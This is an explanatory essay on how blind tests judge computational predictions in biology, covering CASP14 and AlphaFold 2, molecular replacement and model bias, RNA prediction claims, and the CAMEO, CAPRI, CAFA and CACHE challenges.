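In 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 beat the other entrants in the fourteenth round of CASP (CASP14) by so much that the organisers worried about cheating. Its median GDT_TS was 92.4, according to Science's *'The game has changed.' AI triumphs at solving protein structures* (2020).

### The leap in 2020

Typical scores for the hardest proteins were about 20 in 1994 and about 40 in 2016, according to Science. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached about 60 on some of them in 2018. Two years later, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 87 on the hardest targets, 25 points above the next best predictions.

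The lead varied a lot between targets. Alexander and colleagues list the best and second-best scores for some of them. For part of a protein called JBP3, the best model scored 96.1 and the runner-up 61.0. For a simple coil of helices, the top two scores were 93.0 and 92.6.

About two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's models scored above 90, according to CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). Above that level, the remaining differences are about as large as the expected experimental error. These scores covered single proteins and parts of proteins, not complexes. AlphaFold 2 did noticeably badly on one protein made of 52 small repeating segments.

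A leap like this could come from a much better program or from access to most of the answers, and the scores alone can't show which.

### The transporter that looked stolen

Cedric Govaerts of the Université libre de Bruxelles described his own suspicions on a mailing list for crystallographers. His group had worked for about ten years on a transporter, a protein that carries substances across a cell membrane. A journal had just accepted their paper when CASP asked for targets, so he offered the protein, which became target T1024. He gave the organisers the sequence but didn't tell them about the other molecules he had found attached to it.

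Less than a month later, the organisers sent him the best model. They had divided the transporter into two halves, which move relative to each other when it works. The model had an RMSD of 0.7 Å on one half and 0.6 Å on the other. Govaerts's group began to suspect fraud, because the transporter's coordinates had gone over the internet several times in exchanges with colleagues. The organisers replied that his was not the only target a predictor had "nailed", so he had no reason to suspect wrongdoing.

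This reply deals with only one kind of leak. Intercepting Govaerts's emails would have revealed one structure, which would not have helped with proteins from the other laboratories. There were 39 of these laboratories in the round, in 15 countries. But somebody with access to the organisers' files, or to unreleased entries in the PDB, could have taken many structures and would also have done well on many targets.

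Govaerts's account contains better evidence against theft. AlphaFold 2 did less well on the complete transporter than on its two halves, but a person who copied the structure would also have known how the halves fit together. Many other groups also did very well on this protein, so it was easier to predict than Govaerts had thought. Neither point is conclusive, since a careful cheat could introduce errors on purpose.

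An organiser can look for a central leak by comparing an entrant's scores on structures already solved when it submitted its predictions with its scores on structures solved later. Suppose an entrant averages 90 on the first group and 65 on the second, while a baseline program averages 60 on both. Because the baseline does equally well on both groups, they are probably equally hard, so a leak is a serious possibility. Without the baseline, the gap might only mean that the later structures were harder to predict, because difficult proteins take laboratories longer to solve.

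The assessors did find copied answers in another part of CASP14, the refinement category, where groups tried to improve a rough model they were given. Nobody had stolen the answers, because the organisers had handed out two starting models for seven of the targets, typically one from a server and one from AlphaFold 2, without naming their makers. *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement* (Millán, Keegan and colleagues, 2021) reports that one group recognised the better model and submitted it as an improved version of the worse one. The assessors excluded those entries, since the category was meant to test whether groups could improve a model rather than recognise a good one.

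### A protein nobody had solved

Andrei Lupas, a CASP assessor at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology, set a challenge to find out whether DeepMind was cheating. His group had spent ten years on a membrane protein from archaea, an ancient group of microbes. The group had X-ray data from crystals of the protein but had never been able to work out its structure, so there was no solved structure for DeepMind to copy.

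AlphaFold 2 predicted that a protein had three parts, with two long helical arms in the middle. Lupas's group used this model to make sense of its X-ray data within half an hour. Lupas told Science that DeepMind "could not possibly have cheated on this".

The protein appears to be CASP14 target T1100, which also has two very long helices and resisted earlier attempts. If it is, the test was less decisive than Lupas's remark suggests. Airlie McCoy, Massimo Sammito and Randy Read report in *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* that laboratory structures of individual parts of the protein already existed, although these had not been enough to solve the crystal. Several models submitted to CASP worked, they report, including AlphaFold 2's.

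The success of other models matters because it changes what one should expect from a cheat. Suppose a program with a real breakthrough would solve such a crystal 90 percent of the time. A cheat with no answer to copy would have to use an ordinary program, which would solve it 5 percent of the time. A success then multiplies the odds in favour of a real breakthrough by

0.90 / 0.05 = 18.

If ordinary programs solve the crystal half the time, the same success multiplies the odds by only 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8.

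Target T1058 is better evidence on this point. The laboratory working on it had failed to solve the crystal using related structures, pieces of those structures and models from CASP's servers, but then solved it with the help of AlphaFold 2's models. Alexander and colleagues count five targets that laboratories solved using CASP models. An organiser who suspects a leak should therefore look for an unsolved target on which ordinary programs have already failed.

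### How molecular replacement works

Lupas's group used molecular replacement, a technique that gets around a gap in the data from X-ray crystallography while testing a predicted structure against those data.

When X-rays pass through a crystal, they produce a pattern of thousands of spots on a detector. Each spot corresponds to a wave of electron density that runs through the crystal. The brightness of the spot gives the height of the wave, called its amplitude. It does not give the phase, which is the position of the wave's crests. To find the atoms, a crystallographer has to add up all the waves. Leaving out a constant, the sum is

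density at a point = sum over all spots of F × cos(2πd − φ),

where F is the amplitude, φ is the phase and d is the distance from a fixed origin to the point, counted in wavelengths. Two waves of height 1 add up to 2 where their crests coincide and cancel where a crest meets a trough. The detector records the same two spots in both cases, so the crystallographer can't tell where the density is without the phases.

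Molecular replacement borrows the missing phases from a model:

1. The crystallographer prepares the model, for example by cutting off the parts that the predictor marked as doubtful and giving less weight to atoms with large estimated errors.
2. A program searches for the model's orientation in the crystal, which takes three angles to describe, and for its position, which takes three distances. If the crystal's repeating unit contains several copies of the protein, the program has to place each one.
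3. For each placement, the program calculates the spots that the model would produce and compares them with the measured ones.
4. Once a placement fits well, the crystallographer combines its calculated phases with the measured amplitudes to make a first map of the density.
5. The map shows where the model is incomplete or wrong. The crystallographer corrects the model, calculates better phases from it, and repeats the process.

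The program scores a placement by its log-likelihood gain:

LLG = ln(probability of the data given the placed model) − ln(probability of the data given the same atoms at random).

Millán and colleagues write that a search with an LLG above 60 is usually correct. Taken literally, an LLG of 60 means the placed model makes the measurements about 10²⁶ times as probable as randomly scattered atoms do. The threshold must be high because the program tries a great many placements, and some wrong ones will fit slightly better than random atoms.

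A wrong model nearly always fails this test. The program can turn and shift the model, but that adjusts only six numbers per copy, far too few to make a wrong shape reproduce thousands of measured brightnesses. The predictor can't adjust the model to fit the measurements, because only the laboratory has them. With fairly blurry data, at a resolution of about 3 Å, a model of the whole protein typically has to be within 1 Å of the true structure.

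Sharper data make for a weaker test of a whole model. McCoy and colleagues explain that at a resolution better than about 2.2 Å, a short piece of helix can be enough to start the process. A success then shows only that some part of the model was right. Proteins made of long coiled helices can also produce false solutions, because a helix in the wrong place may still reproduce the regular pattern in the data.

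### Thirty-one of thirty-four crystals

McCoy and colleagues tried molecular replacement with AlphaFold 2's models on 34 crystal structures from CASP14. They solved 31 of them and partly solved two others. The standard procedure was enough for 28 of the 31.

The one complete failure was T1048, a single long helix that winds around copies of itself. AlphaFold 2 predicted a smoothly curved helix, but the real one has a kink. The researchers solved the crystal structure with a generic helix of 20 amino acids, which could match short sections of the real one. One partial success was a very large enzyme that CASP had divided into nine targets. The crystal's repeating unit contained two copies of the enzyme, making 18 pieces, and the researchers placed 12 of them.

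They counted a crystal as solved if the density map from an automatically rebuilt model had a correlation above 0.3 with the map from the final structure. That is a modest requirement, and a laboratory would have had to do more work by hand before publishing the results. The success rate is still impressive compared with earlier rounds. According to Millán and colleagues, only 33 of 1,588 models predicted in 2006 for proteins with close templates were more useful for molecular replacement than the best template.

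The 31 successes show that AlphaFold 2's models agreed with both the raw X-ray data and the laboratories' interpretation of that data. They are much weaker evidence against cheating, because laboratories had solved most of these crystals without AlphaFold 2, and a model copied from a stolen structure would pass molecular replacement easily.

### When a prediction helps to make the answer

Govaerts obtained the phases for his target by experiment, so no prediction influenced the structure, but somebody could have stolen it. Lupas's group produced its structure with the help of a prediction, which could have influenced the result, but nobody could have stolen the structure before it existed.

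This can bias the answer towards the prediction. The amplitudes in the first map come from the experiment, but the phases come from the model. Phases affect a map so strongly that the map may seem to show the model's atoms even where the crystal has none. A crystallographer who trusts the map may build the predictor's mistake into the experimental structure. If CASP scores the prediction against that structure, the predictor gets credit for the mistake.

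Crystallographers have several ways to detect this bias. The most common is to set aside a small share of the spots, often 5 to 10 percent, before adjusting the structure to the data. They then measure how badly the structure predicts the spots they set aside:

R-free = sum of |measured amplitude − calculated amplitude| / sum of measured amplitudes.

If the measured amplitudes of three such spots are 100, 50 and 30 and the calculated ones are 90, 60 and 30, R-free is 20/180, or 11 percent. Real proteins have thousands of spots and higher R-free values, and atoms placed at random usually give about 59 percent. In the study of 34 crystals, one part of target T1030 still had an R-free above 50 percent after the program placed it, so McCoy and colleagues counted that crystal as only partly solved.

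R-free describes the whole structure, so a few misplaced amino acids in a large protein hardly change it. To check a small region, crystallographers delete it from the model, adjust the remaining atoms and calculate a new electron density map. If density for the missing region reappears, the experimental data support it, because the phases were calculated without those atoms.

Density for something that the model never contained is also good evidence. Govaerts found a lipid, a fatty molecule, inside his transporter, which was a complete surprise. If he had got his phases from a predicted model without a lipid, the lipid's appearance in the map would have shown that the phases were roughly right. The laboratory behind T1058 had another safeguard, because its phases did not come from the prediction alone. It combined molecular replacement with phase information from an experiment that measures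 how certain atoms scatter X-rays.

These tests work poorly where the crystal is disordered and the map is faint. McCoy and colleagues warn that tying the structure to the model in these regions may improve the overall fit. In an extreme case, a laboratory might use data too poor to determine a structure without the model, and the data would "only verify the model". AlphaFold 2's five models for a target are also usually almost identical, even where they are wrong, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

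The effect on the CASP14 results was probably small. Laboratories used CASP models to solve five of the 57 targets that remained after cancellations. Even if bias had added ten points to the score on each of the five, the average over all 57 would have risen by less than one point. Organisers should still mark such targets and report the results without them. They can also score the models directly against the X-ray data, although some laboratories can't share their data before publication.

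### Success in other people's hands

Later rounds provided the most convincing evidence that AlphaFold 2's success was real. DeepMind published the program's method and source code in 2021, and most of the groups that did best on single proteins in the 2022 round used AlphaFold 2 in some way. After the 2024 round, Yuan and colleagues wrote that predicting the overall fold of a single compact protein unit was "nearly solved".

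Answers stolen in 2020 could not have helped other groups with new proteins in 2022 and 2024. These later successes therefore rule out the most important suspicion, that AlphaFold 2 couldn't really predict structures. They don't prove that every answer in CASP14 stayed secret, and a few leaks could still have raised the program's scores slightly.

Anyone who runs a blind test can use this check, but it is slow. If a company keeps its program private, the organisers also need its cooperation for every new test and some assurance that the company is entering the same program again.

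### Claims about RNA

Blind tests have also contradicted claims of success. CASP added RNA in 2022, with 12 targets and 25 research groups. The top-ranked groups did not use deep learning, the kind of AI behind AlphaFold.

Despite this, some developers have claimed that deep learning has solved RNA and DNA structure prediction. CASP rejects these claims in its call for CASP17 targets, citing two blind tests. Results for RNA were poor in the 2024 round, and in a later competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, deep learning again usually did no better than classical methods. The organisers don't name the papers they are disputing, so readers can't check how far any developer overstated a result.

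Lee, He and colleagues reported the results of the Kaggle competition in a preprint in December 2025. Its title, *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition*, attributes the progress to templates. In a code competition, entrants submit a program instead of a set of answers, and the host runs it on questions the entrants have not seen. A biologist therefore can't repair the program's output by hand, which was possible during CASP's three-day window for servers. But the host has to limit computing time, which excludes slow methods.

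Two contests are better evidence than one, but these two were not fully independent. Kryshtafovych and several others co-wrote both the Kaggle preprint and the CASP16 assessment of RNA. A shared choice of measures or view of what counts as success could have affected both.

Zhang (2026), in *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构*, reports that RNAbpFlow, an AI model from Virginia Tech, correctly predicted 12 of 14 RNA structures in a blind test on an international benchmark, while AlphaFold 3 got eight right. The developers published the work in *Nature Methods* and planned to enter a new version in CASP that summer.

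The difference between 12 and eight is less impressive than it looks. In the case most favourable to RNAbpFlow, it got all of AlphaFold 3's eight targets right and another four as well. The two programs then disagreed on only four targets. If they were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of the four, and the chance that one of them would win all four is

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8.

If AlphaFold 3 instead got some targets right that RNAbpFlow missed, the evidence is weaker still.

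RNAbpFlow also needs more than the sequence. It uses base pairs, the places where two building blocks of the RNA stick together. If the pairs come from the experimental structure, the input contains part of the answer. If another program predicts them from the sequence, the test is fair, but its result depends on both programs. Zhang does not report where the pairs came from, or whether the developers finalized their predictions before the 14 structures were public. If they used an old benchmark after its answers came out, the test was retrospective, even if the questions came from a blind contest.

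A CASP round largely answers these questions, because the predictor receives a sequence whose structure is not public and has to find or predict everything else. This makes CASP a better test of what a biologist with a new RNA could expect. A method can do well on familiar RNAs and still fail on unfamiliar ones, so a poor CASP result doesn't mean that the published figures were false or the developers dishonest. The result also applies only to the programs that entered, and the organisers write that new deep learning methods for RNA are appearing quickly.

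### What CASP17 has added so far

CASP17 was the next chance to test such methods. For the first time, the Protein Structure Prediction Center also asked groups to estimate the accuracy of their own RNA models, so the results can show whether those estimates are low when the models are wrong.

The early news from the Nankai and Tianjin team, which placed first on single proteins and on protein complexes, reveals little about how well it predicts RNA structure. Mao and Yang report that the team led the servers on complexes of proteins with RNA or DNA when both prediction stages were combined, but an expert group may have done better. The team also came first at estimating the accuracy of models of protein complexes and of single RNA or DNA molecules, but a program can be good at recognising poor RNA models without being able to produce good ones. Mao and Yang mention no result for predicting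 the structure of RNA on its own.

First places in so many categories are unlikely to be pure luck, even with 269 registered groups. But the categories overlap, since a team that models single proteins well also has an advantage on complexes. Meng Xiangfei, one of the team's leaders, also said its models had already brought real progress in screening antibody drugs and studying viral diseases, but CASP did not test that claim.

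## How to get a true answer when nobody holds one yet

CASP couldn't test Meng's claim about antibody drugs because it can only use questions that some laboratory is already answering for its own reasons. Biologists have many questions that no laboratory is already answering, such as what a newly discovered protein does in the cell or which molecules will bind to it. Organisers of other challenges collect answers just before publication, wait until somebody finds them, or pay for the experiments themselves.

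### Answers that are about to come out

CAMEO is an automated weekly challenge built on new PDB entries. The PDB publishes the sequences of these entries on Saturday and their structures on the following Wednesday. In between, CAMEO sends the sequences to prediction servers, and it scores the servers' models once the structures are out.

A weekly test also produces far more data than CASP. If 20 proteins a week are suitable, a server is tested on 1,040 a year, while CASP has about 100 targets every two years. For a server that is right half the time, the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy shrinks from about ±10 percentage points to about ±3.

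Frequent testing also gives developers more chances to pick a version that fits the benchmark by luck, as Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Critical assessment in the age of AI*. CAMEO's questions change every week, so a version that scored well by luck one week has to succeed again on different proteins the next.

CAMEO's main weakness is that its targets are whatever structures laboratories have just deposited. According to Schwartz and colleagues, over 70 percent of newly determined structures were at least 95 percent similar in sequence to earlier ones until structural genomics centres began to look for novel structures. The four-day window also excludes human experts and slow programs.

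CASP inspired both CAMEO and CAPRI, according to *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* (Belsom, Schneider and colleagues, 2016). CAPRI's questions come from laboratories that have solved a complex but not yet published it. Predictors work out how the separate proteins fit together, a task called docking.

Secrecy matters because a retrospective docking test can give away part of the answer. Nealon, Philomina and McGuffin (2017) distinguish two kinds of docking in *Predictive and Experimental Approaches for Elucidating Protein–Protein Interactions and Quaternary Structures*. In bound docking, a developer separates the proteins in a known complex and has the program reassemble it. In unbound docking, the program starts from structures that laboratories solved separately. Proteins often change shape when they attach to each other, so the halves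 of a known complex already have the right shape to fit. A program can therefore do well on bound docking but fail at the task biologists have, which is to predict a complex from separately solved structures.

Blind rounds have also corrected expectations about which methods work. The docking program RosettaDock allows proteins to flex, as real ones do, while ZDOCK treats them as rigid. Nealon and colleagues report that in CAPRI's rounds 6 to 12 the rigid approach was more successful on a number of targets, although RosettaDock's developers had put substantial effort into flexibility. A flexible program has many more arrangements to search, and it may never reach the right one if it can't try enough of them.

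CAPRI has too few targets because solving the structure of a complex is slow and expensive, and the crystals may never form. As a result, much of the field faces the same uncertainty as CASP's eight immune complexes.

The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, which keeps an archive of small-molecule crystal structures, has run its own blind tests since 1999. Predictors receive a drawing of a molecule's chemical bonds and predict how copies of the molecule pack into a crystal, while crystallographers withhold the measured structure. Drug companies care about packing because it can change how a drug dissolves. The seventh test, with results published in 2024, had seven targets. Many methods found the known crystal structures of a small, flexible farm chemical, but few succeeded on the more complicated targets.

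In these tests, unusually, the measured answer may not be the only correct one, because many substances can crystallise in more than one form and the laboratory may have found only some of them. If a predicted form doesn't match the measured one, the prediction may be wrong, or it may describe a form that nobody has made yet.

### Waiting for the answer

The same problem is much larger in the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), which tests predictions of what proteins do. Predictors describe each protein with terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for a protein's chemical activity, the larger process it contributes to and its location in the cell.

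CAFA's organisers do not need to know any of the answers. They release a large set of proteins whose functions nobody has established by experiment. According to *ProLanGO*, a paper by one group of entrants, predictors usually have about four months to make their predictions. The organisers then wait six to 12 months while biologists publish new results and databases record them. *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods* explains that only some of the proteins gain an experimental annotation in that time, and the organisers score the predictions on those.

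Collecting predictions before many of the answers exist, and before anyone knows which proteins will count towards the score, gives good protection against leakage. An entrant can't concentrate on those proteins, and an organiser can't pick ones that suit a friend. A predictor whose own laboratory is about to publish a result would still have an advantage, but only on that result.

The challenge has run every three years since 2010 (*Protein function prediction with gene ontology*), and about 100 laboratories take part (*The field of protein function prediction as viewed by different domain scientists*). The organisers' report on the third round, *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations*, concludes that predictions of chemical activity and biological processes had improved slightly over time, but predictions of location had not.

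### Correct predictions that count as errors

Suppose a protein both repairs DNA and helps cells divide. Within a year of the deadline, a laboratory proves that it repairs DNA, but nobody tests whether it helps cells divide. A program that predicted both functions is marked right on one and wrong on the other, while a program that predicted only DNA repair gets a perfect score.

Leaving out proteins without any new annotation does not solve this, because information is also missing for the proteins that gained one. The databases record the functions biologists have shown a protein to have, but rarely those they have shown it to lack, so an untested function looks the same as an absent one.

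*Characterizing the state of the art in the computational assignment* describes an earlier test called Mousefunc, in which nine groups predicted the functions of mouse genes from disguised data, with a tenth of the genes held back for scoring. When the groups' combined predictions included 20 percent of the true functions (recall), 41 percent of the predictions were correct (precision).

The assessors then took 36 predictions that the programs had scored highly but that counted as wrong, and looked for evidence in the scientific literature. They found support for around 60 percent of them. If the same were true of every apparent error, the real precision would be

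41% + 0.60 × 59% = 76%.

That figure is probably too high. The assessors chose predictions with high scores, which are more likely to be right than the rest. Someone who looks for support for a particular claim may also accept weak evidence. With only 36 cases, the 60 percent could be off by about 16 points in either direction by chance. But even if only a quarter of the apparent errors were right, precision would rise from 41 to 56 percent.

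Scores can be too low by different amounts for different programs, which can change the ranking. Suppose program A makes 100 predictions about functions that biologists often test, and 70 are right. Program B makes 100 predictions about functions that biologists rarely test, and 90 are right. If laboratories confirm 80 percent of A's correct predictions before scoring and 30 percent of B's, A gets 56 points and B gets 27, even though B made more correct predictions.

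Biologists concentrate their attention on a small number of proteins. Schwartz and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 600,000 publications on about 20,000 human genes, in which a handful of proteins had thousands of publications each and hundreds had none. Genetic evidence links many of the neglected genes to disease, so a gene can be important even if few biologists study it.

A program can even score well by exploiting this pattern without learning much biology. Researchers who reanalysed the Mousefunc data and other gene networks found that assigning every function to the genes with the most connections worked surprisingly well. Well-studied genes probably have more connections on record, so a program that follows this rule may partly be predicting where biologists will look next. A challenge's designer can guard against this by entering the rule as a baseline.

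### Filling the gaps

The easiest remedy is to score the same predictions again later. As laboratories test more functions, some predictions that were marked wrong turn out to be correct. The organisers only need to keep the original files, but the programs may be out of date by the second scoring, and functions that nobody studies stay untested.

If organisers instead ignored untested predictions, a program could assign every function to every protein and almost never lose a point, because negative results rarely reach the databases.

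For the third round, CAFA's organisers arranged experiments that produced new annotations for more than 1,000 genes. Laboratories screened mutants from across the genomes of a yeast, *Candida albicans*, and a bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, to find genes involved in movement and in forming biofilms, the layers that microbes build on surfaces. If a mutant missing one gene still forms a normal biofilm, that is evidence that the gene isn't needed to form one. A prediction that contradicts this evidence is much more likely to be a real error, though it might still be right, because another gene may have taken over the missing gene's job.

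The organisers also tested selected fruit fly genes that they suspected of a role in long-term memory. Such an experiment can show how many of the selected genes matter, but not how many important genes the programs missed, because nobody tested the others. If the predictions determine which genes a laboratory tests, the entrants also gain some influence over the questions.

In the yeast and the flies, the best methods did significantly better than the baselines, though the organisers still saw much room for improvement. A screen of this kind determines which genes in a whole genome have one particular function, while CAFA entrants predict thousands of functions. Such screens are therefore good for checking a few important functions thoroughly, but too expensive to run for all of them.

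### Making the answer to order

A chemist who wants to know whether a molecule binds to a protein can't wait for someone else to publish the answer, because that molecule may never be tested. In November 2020, about 80 scientists from industry, universities and funding agencies met online to discuss this problem, which led to the Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments (CACHE). A hit is a molecule that binds to a protein well enough to be a credible starting point for a drug.

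Ackloo, Al-awar, Moult and colleagues wrote the founding paper, *CACHE (Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments)*. Unlike CASP, CACHE has to run its own experiments. The organisers choose the protein, teams propose molecules, and a central laboratory obtains and tests them. The teams have no say in how the tests are done.

Binding is also harder to score than structure. A protein usually has one structure that an experiment can reveal, but many different molecules may bind to it, some more useful than others. The founders therefore wanted the criteria for success published in advance and binding measured in at least two ways for every protein.

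The usual measure of binding strength is the dissociation constant, K_D, the concentration at which a molecule occupies half of the protein's binding sites. A lower K_D means tighter binding. For simple binding at a concentration c,

share of sites occupied = c / (c + K_D).

At a concentration of 100 micromolar (μM, millionths of a mole per litre), a molecule with a K_D of 150 μM occupies 40 percent of the sites, while one with a K_D of 1 μM occupies 99 percent. Laboratories can therefore detect weak binders only at high concentrations, where many molecules clump together or fall out of solution. Clumps can stick to almost any protein and look like hits, so the weaker the expected binding, the more false positives a laboratory has to rule out.

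### The first CACHE challenge

The first challenge concerned LRRK2, the protein most often mutated in inherited Parkinson's disease. Teams had to find molecules that bind in the central hole of its doughnut-shaped WDR domain. The PDB contained a structure of this domain with nothing bound in the hole, and nobody had reported a molecule that binds to the domain. The organisers therefore had no correct answer to leak, and they didn't know whether one existed.

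*CACHE Challenge #1* (Li, Ackloo and colleagues) describes how the organisers chose the teams. Each applicant rated five other applications without knowing whose they were, and the 25 with the highest scores received an invitation, because the laboratory did not have the resources to test more. This is a reasonable way to ration places, but a method that other experts find implausible may never be tested, even if it works.

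The 23 teams that finished had two months to choose up to 100 molecules each, mostly from a catalogue of 36 billion that the supplier Enamine offers to make on request. The molecules had to be small enough for a drug and free of highly reactive parts. Enamine made 93 percent of those ordered, and the laboratory ended up with 1,955.

The main test was surface plasmon resonance (SPR). The laboratory fixed the protein to a chip, washed each molecule over it and measured how much stuck. It tested every molecule at 50 and 100 μM, then retested 440 promising ones over a range of concentrations. Of these, 73 molecules from 18 teams had a K_D below 150 μM, a hit rate of 3.7 percent of all the molecules tested.

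Several controls suggested that many of the 73 were false positives:

- Seventeen also bound to an unrelated protein.
- Thirty-seven showed signs of poor solubility when the laboratory shone a laser through the solution to look for particles.
- The laboratory tried 11 in a second binding test, based on magnetic signals from fluorine atoms, and only two passed.

One molecule did appear in a crystal of the protein, but it was between two copies of the protein instead of in the hole. To check whether this was an accident of crystallisation, the laboratory made a version of the protein with a bulky amino acid blocking that spot. The molecule bound to this version just as well in solution, so it probably binds somewhere else when there is no crystal. A positive binding test had shown that the molecule binds to the protein, but not that it binds where the team predicted.

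### Follow-up molecules as a control

The organisers nevertheless let all 73 molecules through. CACHE explains on its results page that the first round is meant to avoid false negatives and the second to avoid false positives. A method may find a molecule of the right general shape that dissolves poorly, and dropping it early would penalise the method for a fault a chemist could fix.

In the second round, each successful team could choose up to 50 analogs, close chemical relatives of its hits. Some analogs should fit too if the hit really fits a pocket in the protein, but none should show a signal if the original one came from an impurity in one bottle.

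The 18 teams chose 714 analogs of only 42 of the hits, partly because suppliers did not offer suitable analogs of the others. Of the 714, 31 (4.3 percent) had a K_D below 150 μM, hardly better than the 3.7 percent for the original picks. For 23 of the 42 hits, no analog met that threshold, and one team tested 49 analogs of a single hit without success. A small chemical change can destroy real binding, so these failures don't prove that all 23 hits were false. But analogs of 42 real binders would probably have done better.

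The second round also gave better evidence for one team's answer. The original molecule had a K_D of 123 μM and tended to clump. A relative containing fluorine bound more tightly (K_D of 56 μM), stayed in solution and gave a clear signal in the fluorine test. If the first-round rules had been stricter, the organisers would have rejected the team's method.

Five experts from drug companies and a research firm judged the evidence, each giving a team up to five points. They accepted seven series of related molecules from seven teams, all confirmed by two different kinds of binding test. These were the first molecules known to bind this part of LRRK2. They bound weakly, with K_D values from 18 to 140 μM, whereas drug developers often look for binding a thousand times tighter.

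### What the ranking can show

The seven teams scored 16 to 18 out of 25, and the next team scored 15. Li and colleagues caution that the challenge identifies methods that worked but can't show that the others failed. The fluorine test works only on molecules that contain fluorine. The other confirming test measures whether a molecule changes the temperature at which the protein unfolds, and it can miss real binders. CACHE therefore has a smaller version of CAFA's problem, because a correct answer can fail for lack of a suitable test.

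In *Cache*, a team that used the Rosetta software reports one hit in the first round and four more potential binders in the second. Only one of these had partial support from another kind of test, and the team appropriately cautions that the quality of its binders remains uncertain.

Luck explains some of the differences between teams, but probably not all of them. If every team had a true hit rate of 3.7 percent and submitted 85 molecules, each would have about a 4 percent chance of finding nothing. At that rate, about one of the 23 teams would be expected to find nothing, but five did. The comparison is rough because some teams chose groups of similar molecules, which tend to succeed or fail together. Many first-round hits were also doubtful, so some teams may just have been better at choosing sticky molecules.

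The published results compare the teams only with each other, so they don't show how much better any team did than chance. Organisers could find out by having the laboratory test a few hundred molecules drawn at random from those in the catalogue that meet the same rules on size and reactivity. A hit rate of 3.7 percent would be evidence of skill if 1 percent of the random molecules passed the first test, but little evidence of it if 3 percent did.

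Chemists often look through a program's suggestions before choosing, so the result also reflects their judgment. Li and colleagues suggest that teams could submit their software in a package for the organisers to run, as in the Kaggle contest on RNA. A company that wants to hire a whole team may still care more about how the team's chemists and software perform together.

### When teams choose familiar answers

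Because teams choose which molecules the laboratory tests, they can choose ones that resemble known binders. *CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard this is to prevent. The challenge's target was part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Researchers already knew many molecules that bind there, most of which imitate adenine, a component of the protein's natural partner. The organisers asked for new types of molecules without a carboxylic acid, a chemical group that often causes trouble in cells.

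Twenty-three teams chose 1,739 molecules. Over 85 percent were chemically new, although about 15 percent still contained the unwanted acid. Only 28 molecules from nine teams passed the tests, and 27 of those had the familiar adenine-like part. The other molecule was novel and had a K_D of 28 μM, but its team chose follow-up molecules that weren't close relatives, so it could not be confirmed in the second round.

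A simple hit rate would have rewarded teams for copying known binders, so the organisers had three chemists judge each hit's novelty separately from its strength. The team with the most hits and the strongest evidence got no credit for novelty. The protein evolved to recognise adenine, so the catalogue may contain few other kinds of molecules that fit, and the result doesn't prove that the programs are unable to find new kinds of binders.

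The organisers also asked every team to pick the binders from the same 1,739 molecules, including those their rivals had chosen. A different team came first on this task. In the first challenge, the same exercise had produced too few hits to show a significant difference, so the organisers ignored it. Like CASP's contest in picking the best of 8,000 models, the exercise tests a team's ability to recognise a good answer separately from its ability to produce one.

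Even with two or more experiments, the truth was not always clear. The laboratory soaked all 1,739 molecules into crystals of the protein and found that 44 bound. Only 22 of these had already shown binding in SPR. The others may bind too weakly for SPR to detect. If so, they are correct answers to whether a molecule can bind, but poor answers to whether it could lead to a drug. An organiser has to decide beforehand which question the test is meant to answer.

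Neither challenge showed a clear advantage for AI. In the first, two of the seven successful teams used only conventional software, and in the third, four of the seven methods the organisers highlighted relied purely on physics. One of the better molecules in the third came from a volunteer playing a drug-design game on the Foldit platform, with specialist software checking the designs afterwards. These findings apply to the programs that entered, which were old by the time the papers came out.

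### Money, donors and partial answers

A CACHE challenge lasts around 18 to 24 months, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of Conscience, the organisation that helps run CACHE. A team spends about $50,000 per round, including two full-time employees for two months, computing and the molecules. CACHE pays for the laboratory tests.

At that price, the 23 teams in the first round of the LRRK2 challenge and the 18 in the second would have spent about $2 million, or nearly $300,000 for each of the seven confirmed series. These figures are rough because they apply a current estimate to an older challenge and leave out the laboratory's own costs. Most of the challenge's value comes from the failures, which show other chemists which predictions not to trust.

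An organiser can avoid most laboratory costs by persuading companies to donate unpublished measurements. The Drug Design Data Resource (D3R) ran a series of blind challenges this way. Li and colleagues don't consider such tests prospective, because the experiments were complete before the predictions were made. The tests are still prospective in the sense used here if the data stay secret until the deadline. A drawback is that the donor decides which molecules to include.

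D3R's series is no longer active. When Ackloo and colleagues proposed CACHE, they wrote that none of the field's earlier challenges was still running. A challenge built on donated data needs a funder and willing donors in every round, but drug companies hold much of the suitable data and usually keep it confidential. D3R's idea has continued in other challenges. Two of CACHE's founders, Rommie Amaro and Michael Gilson, came from D3R, and Gilson later assessed the drug companies' molecules in CASP16.

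A quicker experiment may be enough to check part of an answer. For the 2014 round of CASP, Belsom and colleagues used a chemical that links amino acids lying close together in a protein. They spent two weeks on each of four proteins and found between 201 and 381 linked pairs in each. They expected about 5 percent of the pairs to be wrong. The organisers gave these data to predictors as a hint, but the data helped only slightly. An organiser could instead keep such data secret and use them for scoring. If a model places many of the linked pairs far apart, it is probably wrong, even if nobody knows the full structure. But the laboratory would have to check its samples carefully. One of the four proteins was damaged in shipping and clumped together, which produced many links that did not fit its real structure.

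### The designs side by side

The costs below exclude what laboratories had already spent for their own purposes. CACHE's cost per molecule is a team's spending on the first round divided by 85 to 100 molecules.

| Challenge | Who chooses the question | Who runs the experiment | Delay | Cost per answer | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEO | Laboratories that deposit structures, then fixed rules | The same laboratories | About four days | Very low | Favours proteins that laboratories already study |
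| CAPRI | Laboratories that have solved a complex | The same laboratories | Until the complex is public | Very low | Few targets, all of them solvable by experiment |
| Crystal structure blind tests | The data centre, from unpublished structures | Crystallographers | Months | Low | Unknown crystal forms count as errors |
| CAFA, using new publications | Biologists, through what they decide to study | The same biologists | 6–12 months after the deadline | Very low | Untested functions count as errors |
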